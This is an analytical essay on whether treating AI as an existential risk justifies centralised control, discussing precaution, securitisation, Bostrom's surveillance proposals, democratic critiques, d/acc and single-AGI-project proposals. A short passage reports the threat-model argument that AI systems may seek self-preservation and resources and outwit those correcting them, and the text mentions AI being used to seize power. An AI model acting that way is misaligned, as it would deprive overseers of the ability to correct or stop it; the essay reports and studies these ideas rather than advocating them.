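# Separating AI governance from AI safety: does the existential-risk frame favour centralised control?

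## The two problems and the argument that links existential risk to central control

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two problems, safety and governance, which often arise together. AI safety is the work of stopping AI systems from causing serious harm, through their own behaviour or through misuse. AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and norms that decide who builds and uses AI, for what purposes, and who is accountable for it. Much of the debate on both now centres on the possibility that a very capable AI could end humanity. Some critics hold that basing policy on this fear concentrates power over AI in a few hands, and that governing AI should therefore be treated as a separate problem from making it safe. Others think the two problems cannot be separated, because badly controlled AI and badly controlled power cause each other.

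A pharmacy chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose is a pure safety problem. The patient, the pharmacy and the developer all want the right dose, so a more reliable system would satisfy everyone. A city might also use a program that ranks applicants for public housing exactly by the criteria the city chose. Whether the city should use those criteria, and where a rejected family can appeal, are governance questions that better software can't settle. A driverless taxi that misreads a road closure and injures someone raises both problems. Engineers have to fix the fault, and somebody has to decide how much testing the company owed the public beforehand and who pays for the injury.

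Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a similar distinction with an example adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open is secure. If people in a society do not shoot each other, however, that is mainly because of the laws, liability, training and norms that govern gun owners, rather than the lock. Singhal unusually reserves the word "safety" for the peaceful society and calls the locked gun mere "security", but the distinction is close to the one between safety and governance. Singhal also grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools, like locking up the gun, can lower real risk.

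Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias, surveillance and the private concentration of power. They find that many people who would accept this definition in principle use a narrower one, centred on catastrophes from future systems. They also list governance proposals among the field's growing topics. Their definition makes much of governance part of safety, so anyone who wants to separate the two has to say which harms should be addressed by improving AI systems and which by improving the rules people must follow.

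The same disagreement appears in legislation. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination in ordinary use as a safety matter, with a 2024 California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard of safety and fail the other's.

Governance is broader than regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) counts technical standards, audits, competition policy, public procurement and international cooperation as governance, alongside law. Many of these tools work through several institutions, so the need for more governance does not by itself justify central control.

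Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, who got the golden touch he had asked for and then could not eat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though people dispute the definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to limit the term to extinction, because most of the AI debate uses it that way. The wider definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also covers a dystopia from which nobody can recover, and this matters for the case for central control.

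Alignment differs from control, which is the ability to correct a system or switch it off. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine the two to get four possible outcomes. A powerful AI that is misaligned but still under control does damage that people can repair. One that is aligned but beyond control might treat humanity well, but people would lose agency. Only an AI that is both misaligned and beyond control is catastrophic. The three law professors also ask whose values an aligned system should serve, which turns a technical problem into one of governance.

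The best-known public expression of the worry is a sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. The sentence proposes no law, agency or treaty, and its stated aim, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), is to "open up discussion". The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the press release, calling for global action and pointing to the cooperation that has reduced the risk of nuclear war. But the comparison with pandemics and nuclear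 war leaves the choice of institution open, since a few states hold nuclear weapons while a great many health authorities work to contain pandemics.

### Precaution

Nobody can wait to see whether AGI destroys humanity and then adjust the rules. Environmental lawyers already use the precautionary principle for dangers that science cannot yet confirm or rule out, and versions of that principle vary greatly in strength.

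The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that lack of proof is no reason for inaction. Governments adopted the standard wording in 1992, in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which says they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, does not object to this form, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that a fire is coming.

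The strong form bars an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein takes one version from testimony about human cloning to a US Senate subcommittee, in which the witness wanted risky activities stopped "unless and until" science showed that the damage would not occur. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein borrows, puts two further versions between the weak and strong forms. One requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The other requires anyone running an activity that might cause harm to use the best available protective technology. Applied to AI, Stewart's scale would run from permission to legislate before the evidence is complete, through mandatory safeguards, to a ban on any model whose developer cannot show that it poses no appreciable risk.

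Sunstein rejects the strong form because every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against risk forbids them all. A ban on a new AI model might delay a medicine that the model would have helped to find. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the principle only moves the burden of proof. Regulation applies to a serious threat by default, and whoever wants to go ahead must rebut that presumption, if necessary by showing that the benefits exceed the costs. American law already treats new medicines this way, with the Food and Drug Administration reviewing them before sale. Sachs concedes that the approach does not suit every risk.

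This defence also shows how strong precaution creates authority. Somebody must review the proof and decide whether to accept it, so Sachs proposes a licensing system for chemicals. Licensing gives an agency one decision while many firms go on making medicines, so it centralises much less than a monopoly would. But the analogy is weaker for AGI, because a drug company can run a small trial in which a failure harms few people. If the first serious failure of AGI might leave no chance to try again, it is hard to say what evidence a developer could offer, and requiring proof that no developer can provide would amount to a ban.

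Druzin and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to human extinction. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree on whether the threat exists. The legal basis is weaker than that suggests, since their own notes cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found no authoritative ruling by an international court on the principle's general status, and a scholar who confines it to the environment. The duty they derive also requires only that states regulate AI and cooperate, which is well short of creating a single authority.

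The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy. Its treatment of both haste and delay as risks is closer to the weak form of precaution than to the strong form.

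### Securitisation

Critics of the existential-risk frame often borrow the concept of securitisation from international relations. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory in the 1990s and became known as the Copenhagen School.

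In securitisation, a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something of value, such as a state, a nation or an ecosystem, faces a threat to its survival. This declaration is called a "securitising move". Securitisation succeeds if an audience, which can be the public or a political elite, accepts the claim. The speaker then gains room for an exceptional measure that the ordinary rules would have blocked. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives terrorism as an example: traffic accidents kill more people each year, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

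The 2023 statement fits the first part of this pattern well, because eminent speakers warned of a threat to the survival of all humanity. It proposed no exceptional measure, so on the Copenhagen account it was at most a securitising move. Empirical studies have since examined whether any audience accepted it.

The charge needs two qualifications. First, the theory provides no test of whether a threat is real, and some of the school's critics want climate change securitised so that governments mobilise the resources to deal with it. Second, precaution differs from emergency action. A drug regulator acts under a statute and follows set procedures, and an AI licensing law that a legislature debated and passed would also be part of normal politics, however strict it was.

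### The argument in five steps

The argument from existential risk to central control combines steps from different writers, and many who accept the early steps reject the conclusion. The full argument is as follows.

1. If AGI goes wrong, the harm could be total and irreversible. (Factual)
2. Trial and error is therefore unacceptable, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. (Moral, but it assumes as a fact that no smaller failure would come first)
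3. Prevention must be complete, because any remaining chance of such a harm is too much. (Moral)
4. A single developer outside anyone's control is enough to defeat prevention. (Factual)
5. So someone must have authority over all developers. (Political)

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to the harm in step 1. People might cause it by accident or misuse, for instance with a pathogen that an AI helped them design. Or an AI might pursue goals of its own that conflict with human survival. The argument for the second route is that developers cannot specify exactly what they want, that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that a system able to improve itself could soon outwit anyone who tried to correct it. Expert opinion is divided. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe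 this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though such a catastrophe would not necessarily mean extinction.

Step 2 depends on how fast AI improves. Druzin and colleagues write that humanity may have only one chance to get AGI right, which would be true if a system went from below human ability to far above it in months or minutes. They allow that the climb could take years, or that diminishing returns could stop it. A slow climb would bring smaller failures along the way that institutions could learn from.

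Step 3's demand for complete prevention is easy to miss, and it is a strong one. Sunstein accepts that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention and a lot of money. Saying that no chance is tolerable, whatever removing it would take, adds a moral claim that can be used against the argument's conclusion. On Bostrom's wider definition, a world authority over AI that became a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. If no chance of such a catastrophe is tolerable, we may neither create the authority nor leave developers free, which is Sunstein's paralysis with far more at stake.

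For step 4, Druzin and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require rare knowledge and manufacturing that others can monitor. They write that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, and that the barriers are falling fast. Much of the dispute about central control is about what follows from this. If powerful AI spreads easily, partial control leaves gaps, which supports the argument for central control. But if it spreads so easily that no authority could find every developer, complete prevention is impossible, and the authority would hold great power without providing the protection that justified it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that nobody should seek or expect absolute control over all AI development because capabilities spread quickly to small actors whom the state can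 hardly see. The argument for central control works only if dangerous AI is easy enough to build that one rogue developer matters, but hard enough that an authority can still catch every such developer.

Even if the other steps hold, step 5 establishes less than it appears to, because many national regulators acting under a common agreement can make rules that reach every developer. The need for full coverage does not determine how many authorities should provide it, who should appoint them or who could remove them.

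### Which powers, in whose hands

Centralisation means moving decisions about AI into fewer hands. Proposals for it can differ in which decisions they move and in whether a firm, a state or an international body would make them.

| Decision | A firm | A state | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One company alone can afford the largest models | An agency licenses large training runs | A treaty body caps the computing power in a run |
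| Release | The developer keeps its model's parameters private | An agency approves models before release | Members share one approval standard |
| Use | The developer's terms bind its customers | A law bans certain uses | A treaty bans certain uses |
| Information | Only the developer sees its test results | Developers report incidents to a regulator | Governments pool their reports |
| Power to halt | The developer can shut down its own systems | A government can order a shutdown | A body can order a stop in all member countries |

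A single measure can centralise one kind of control and disperse another. A duty to publish test results leaves the decision to release a model with the firm, but gives outsiders information that only the firm had. The power to halt a system can also be decentralised. Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it, and they may work for the organisation that uses it.

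Firms and states can also reinforce each other. Singhal argues that authority over the meaning of AI failure has "been centralized twice". First, the few companies that build the most capable models wrote the danger thresholds and safeguards for their own models. Then legislatures turned those company documents into legal duties, as in California, where large developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them. This lets the state enforce the frameworks while the companies still decide what counts as dangerous.

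### Three claims that critics run together

Objections to the existential-risk frame often contain three claims: that the risk is not real or is too small to matter, that the risk is real but is a bad frame for policy, and that safety and governance are different problems whatever the size of the risk. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can hold any one without the others.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made two of these claims in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", which is a claim about the risk, and said that putting all the focus on it takes attention from what matters now, which is a claim about the frame. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because focusing on a real danger can still crowd out other work, and fear of an imaginary one might prompt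 useful laws.

Swoboda and colleagues set out as a formal argument the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today. In their version, it distracts because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, and turns public debate, and then legislators' attention, towards the future. They find the claim about hype and investment weak, because the release of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment more simply, and more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but his affiliation does not make it unfair to ask for evidence of cause and effect.

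In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a more careful case against the frame. They accept that existential risk deserves consideration but object to treating it as the main lens. They argue that doing so may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers and found most of the work close to ordinary engineering, with noisy or unusual data as the most common concern. Their method favours that result, because they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", drew mainly on peer-reviewed work, and left out the online forums where much writing on existential risk appears. The review shows that a large body of safety research does not rely on the frame, but a count of papers cannot establish whether the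 frame does the damage they fear.

One can claim that safety and governance are different problems without taking a view on the odds of extinction. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous can still hold that perfectly aligning a system would not settle who commands it or who can remove that person. Such a critic can accept the first four steps of the argument and still say that the fifth needs a separate defence based on legitimacy and accountability. Opponents of the separation reply that it fails in practice, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also what a small group would need to seize power.

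## Bostrom's vulnerable world: from possible catastrophe to surveillance and world government

The best-known argument from possible catastrophe to central control is mostly about technologies other than AI. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

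Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if Szilard kept quiet, other people would soon have the same idea. If a government closed its physics departments, foreign scientists would still make the discovery, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, some people would hide theirs. Even in what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and the curious to destroy many cities, and the survivors to live with informants and constant police raids.

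The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, in which we live now, has three parts:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime that almost everyone condemns.
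- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but far from extinction. He chose this threshold because even people who distrust surveillance might accept it to stop the repeated destruction of whole regions. This is a problem for critics who blame the existential-risk frame for centralisation, because a government that feared engineered viruses could follow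 the same reasoning without considering existential risk.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | What would stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups with a weapon that is easy to make | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance to bring in reluctant states |
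| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | A few powerful states with strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C | A great many people, each doing slight damage for a small gain | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement at home |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | People who wrongly judge that the benefits exceed the risks | More caution, provided that nobody less cautious follows |

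AI appears only briefly in the paper. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might produce a Type-2a vulnerability, and in a note he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone who will take more risk. The dangerous actors in such a race are a handful of firms and states, so an agreement that bound them all would address the danger, and watching every citizen would add little.

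Step 4 of the five-step argument, in which a single uncontrolled developer defeats prevention, describes a Type-1 problem only if almost anyone can be that developer. The cost of building or misusing a dangerous AI therefore strongly affects how much central control the argument supports. Stronger domestic surveillance could even worsen a Type-2a problem. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

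### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world government

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. He concludes that the first two are too weak to offer general protection.

Halting technology would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He supports selective limits, such as discouraging research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. He also supports "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can provide more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

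Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 threats. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore vary by a factor of about 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers about 7.5 per cent of that range on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4).

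For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI programs analyse in real time. If they detect suspicious activity, they pass the feed to a monitoring station, and an officer there can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

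Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it. False alarms may be a bigger problem than money. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of eight billion wearers each day, officers would have to deal with 800,000 false alarms.

Domestic policing can't stop a state that wants to attack, so Bostrom adds global governance. In the first-strike case, a world institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, inspect them all, and perhaps keep its own arsenal. It could also compel reluctant states to monitor their citizens. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, he thinks a country that refused such surveillance because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours terrorists.

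The hypothesis does not specify who should hold this power. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough, and that the solution need not rely only on fully legitimate means. An authority that nobody chose or could remove could therefore provide all the protection the argument requires.

Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a specific threat before building such a system, because surveillance on this scale would take years to set up and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. States could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. One safeguard he suggests is designing the system so that it can operate only with permission from several independent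 parties.

Bostrom claims that if the urn contains a black ball, general protection requires both capacities. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He counts permanent tyranny among their dangers, since a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. But he also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse project begun in a crisis.

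In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions the trend that makes the argument seem urgent. Many people warned at the time that guns, germs and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. The lack of a past trend is weak evidence about sudden discoveries, though, and those worry Bostrom most. Hanson's other objection applies to sudden discoveries too. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and rules designed around a very unlikely extreme may work badly the rest of the time.

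### Hidden values and the "stomp reflex"

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the study of existential risk from within the field. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They argue that the field's most influential writing follows a "techno-utopian approach" built on three beliefs. Transhumanism values developing enhanced beings with richer lives than ours. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome contains the greatest sum of well-being. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

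A definition can contain these values without stating them. Bostrom's earlier work treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would put those two outcomes in the same class. They add that the definition traps people between developing technologies so dangerous that they require ubiquitous surveillance and stopping, which would count as a catastrophe of stagnation. They think states can give up particular technologies, and cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification.

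This criticism fits Bostrom's earlier papers better than *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, whose threshold for devastation is based on deaths and lost income and doesn't require any view about enhanced beings. It does apply to his remark in that paper that a general halt to technology would be an existential catastrophe. But his practical objection to a halt, that nobody could stop invention everywhere, doesn't depend on that remark.

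Cremer and Kemp also call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which goes further than he does. They defend their reading by pointing out that he published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. His argument is still conditional, not a recommendation, but they have reason to worry about how others will use it, because a government that wants more surveillance can claim that the condition holds.

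Kemp calls the political danger the "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and shield it from view. He wrote about such powers for the BBC in 2021, according to CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021). Kemp and Cremer give the example of the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution, and its provisions underpin much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They also argue that normalised emergency powers helped turn the Roman Republic into an empire and Weimar Germany into the Nazi state.

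Cremer and Kemp see nuclear weapons as the closest parallel to AGI, because the threat was real and enormous. The United States responded by giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and by building unprecedented secrecy around its weapons. Cremer and Kemp think the secrecy weakened democratic control and doubt that it did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

The cases show that governments can keep powers they gained through fear, but not how often they do, because Cremer and Kemp don't count the emergencies after which governments gave their powers back. Rome and Weimar also had many other problems. The nuclear case is more complicated than it looks, too. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War. This gave more people the power to launch,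 and so to start a war by mistake, without making any of them more answerable to voters.

There is also statistical evidence from natural disasters. Cremer and Kemp cite a study in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the disaster's size and severity. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) find that basic human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. They think it plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Natural disasters are an imperfect guide to AGI, because surveillance can't prevent an earthquake but might prevent some attacks.

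Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to decide which risks to take. Policies to reduce existential risk would go to deliberative assemblies and then need wider public approval. Cremer and Kemp would also separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are worth protecting, so that researchers could estimate a danger without deciding what society should sacrifice to avoid it. They argue that diverse groups judge hard questions better than a few experts do, and that voters restrain their leaders. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

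Frightened voters may be less restrained. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few great cities would create strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Democratic checks would probably work best if citizens settled the limits of emergency powers in advance, while calm. Bostrom's argument about timing also favours early decisions, though he uses it to support building the system early.

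### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that without central control the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10 per cent, and that central control would cut it to 2 per cent. Control also brings a chance *q* of permanent tyranny, which is a fraction *v* as bad as extinction. If certain extinction counts as a loss of 100 points, the expected losses are:

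- without control: 10 points
- with control: 2 points + *q* × *v*, with *q* in per cent

Control is therefore worthwhile only if *q* × *v* is below 8 points. The acceptable chance of tyranny depends heavily on how bad a person thinks tyranny would be.

| Badness of tyranny compared with extinction (*v*) | Control pays if the chance of tyranny (*q*) is below |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 8% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
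| 0.25 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 80% |

A world without central control could also end in tyranny, for instance if one company or army won the race to AGI, so *q* should include only the extra chance of tyranny that control brings. Bostrom's suggestion that a careful early project might forestall a worse one implies that *q* could be negative. Cremer and Kemp's historical cases give reason to think it is positive and perhaps large, but neither his suggestion nor their cases come close to measuring it.

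The other numbers are just as uncertain. If control reduced the chance of catastrophe only to 7 per cent, the limit would fall from 8 points to 3. The size of that reduction depends largely on technical questions, such as whether inspectors can detect a dangerous training run. The value of *q* depends on who appoints the controllers, who can remove them and when their powers expire. Different experts can study the two sets of questions, but anyone deciding on central control needs the answers to both.

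Some people would rather avoid probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule cannot separate the options here, because control still leaves a 2 per cent chance of extinction. If control worked perfectly and that chance fell to zero, the rule would favour control as long as tyranny was even slightly better than extinction, whether the chance of tyranny was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. But on the wider definition of existential risk, permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe too. If we treat all such catastrophes as equally bad, the worst outcomes are tied again, and we need the probabilities to choose between the options.

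### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts that advanced technology could be catastrophic but wants to reduce the danger without giving central authorities more power. His approach, called defensive accelerationism or d/acc, grew out of his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) reported that the essay responded to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates the idea as building technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence and don't depend on central control. He thinks the two aims support each other, because free and decentralised societies do best when it is easy to defend oneself.

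Buterin's informal Twitter polls suggest that the idea appeals to his followers. In all nine polls, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body (quoted in Clark, 2023, *Import AI 351*). Clark calls the polls "extremely unscientific", and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder may be unusually suspicious of central authority.

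D/acc resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that protection should not concentrate power. Better air filtration, which Bostrom also recommends, is a good example. A school that filters its air makes an engineered virus less dangerous to its pupils without anyone having to monitor biologists.

Defensive technology weakens the case for central control even if it gives only partial protection. Suppose it cut the hypothetical 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent, with no extra risk of tyranny. If central control could still reduce the chance only to 2 per cent, it would remove 4 percentage points of risk instead of 8, and would be worthwhile only if *q* × *v* were below 4.

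If attack improves faster than defence, however, those savings disappear. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of ten attacks gets through is about 10 per cent. With a hundred attacks, it is 63 per cent. Those odds are tolerable if each success does limited damage, as with most computer viruses. But if a single success can devastate civilisation, even a very good defence will eventually fail as attacks become cheaper and more frequent. Bostrom's police would face the same problem, because they too would have to stop every attempt.

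Where defence is hard, Buterin expects a "war of all against all" and eventually "rule by the strongest". In such a world, declining to build a central authority in advance might only mean that a less accountable one emerged from the fighting. D/acc therefore depends on whether defence can technically keep up with attack in the areas where a single failure would be catastrophic, and nobody yet knows whether it can.

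In those areas, defenders also can't safely learn by trial and error. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that engineers usually make a technology safer this way. Defenders can test an air filter against ordinary viruses, but it is much less clear how they would test a defence against an AI more capable than any they had seen.

It can even be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict, years in advance, which inventions will prove riskier, and Bostrom's account of the Cold War contains an example. Hardened missile silos protect a country's weapons from attack, but a country with enough of them would have so many missiles that it might be able to destroy its rival's arsenal in a first strike, and the rival would have reason to attack before that happened.

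Besides defence, Buterin has proposed a "soft pause", according to the news site Coinlive. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give humanity time to prepare for AGI. One critic called this naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost all proposals for dealing with very strong AI are difficult. For the pause to work, somebody would need the power to make the owners of nearly all the world's large data centres comply, at least until it ended.

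## Proposals for a single AGI project or a global ban

Several other proposals would openly create the kind of authority that Buterin's pause would need. Some would centralise capability by having one body build AGI and making everyone else stop. Others would centralise a veto by giving an authority the power to stop everyone, including its own members. Both approaches require someone to find and restrain every other developer, but an authority with only a veto would not also own the most powerful AI in the world.

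### One body that builds AGI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory that would be the only legal place to develop advanced AI. Many other proposals rely on testing a model after training. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must monitor training throughout and be ready to stop it. They conclude that the world needs one facility and a ban everywhere else. That doesn't quite follow, since inspectors could monitor training in several places, and they themselves allow that MAGIC might be a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

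The ban would cover any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to make them provably safe. They would slowly build more capable models only after succeeding. If they couldn't prove safety, they would stop and wait. They would work in a closed facility with no internet connection, under lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left.

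Any country could join MAGIC and share its benefits, which might start with new medicines. But for security reasons, only some members might take part in the most advanced research. The others would then have given up their own AGI projects without being able to see what happened in the one that remained. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify voting rules or a procedure for dismissing the laboratory's managers or closing it. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computing power, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Under its plan, innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. Whether this oversight is democratic depends on whether voters could replace those leaders and experts.

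In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps under contracts like those between the Defense Department and Boeing, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

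His central argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would be safer under government control than under a private company's. He thinks it would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that the head of a private company could use it to overthrow the US government. Courts, constitutions and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and nobody tries to prevent that by giving companies nuclear weapons.

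The weakness of the old restraints is that they depend on people, such as the generals Aschenbrenner mentions who refuse illegal orders. But he says in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with the same AI might likewise not need generals to carry out illegal orders.

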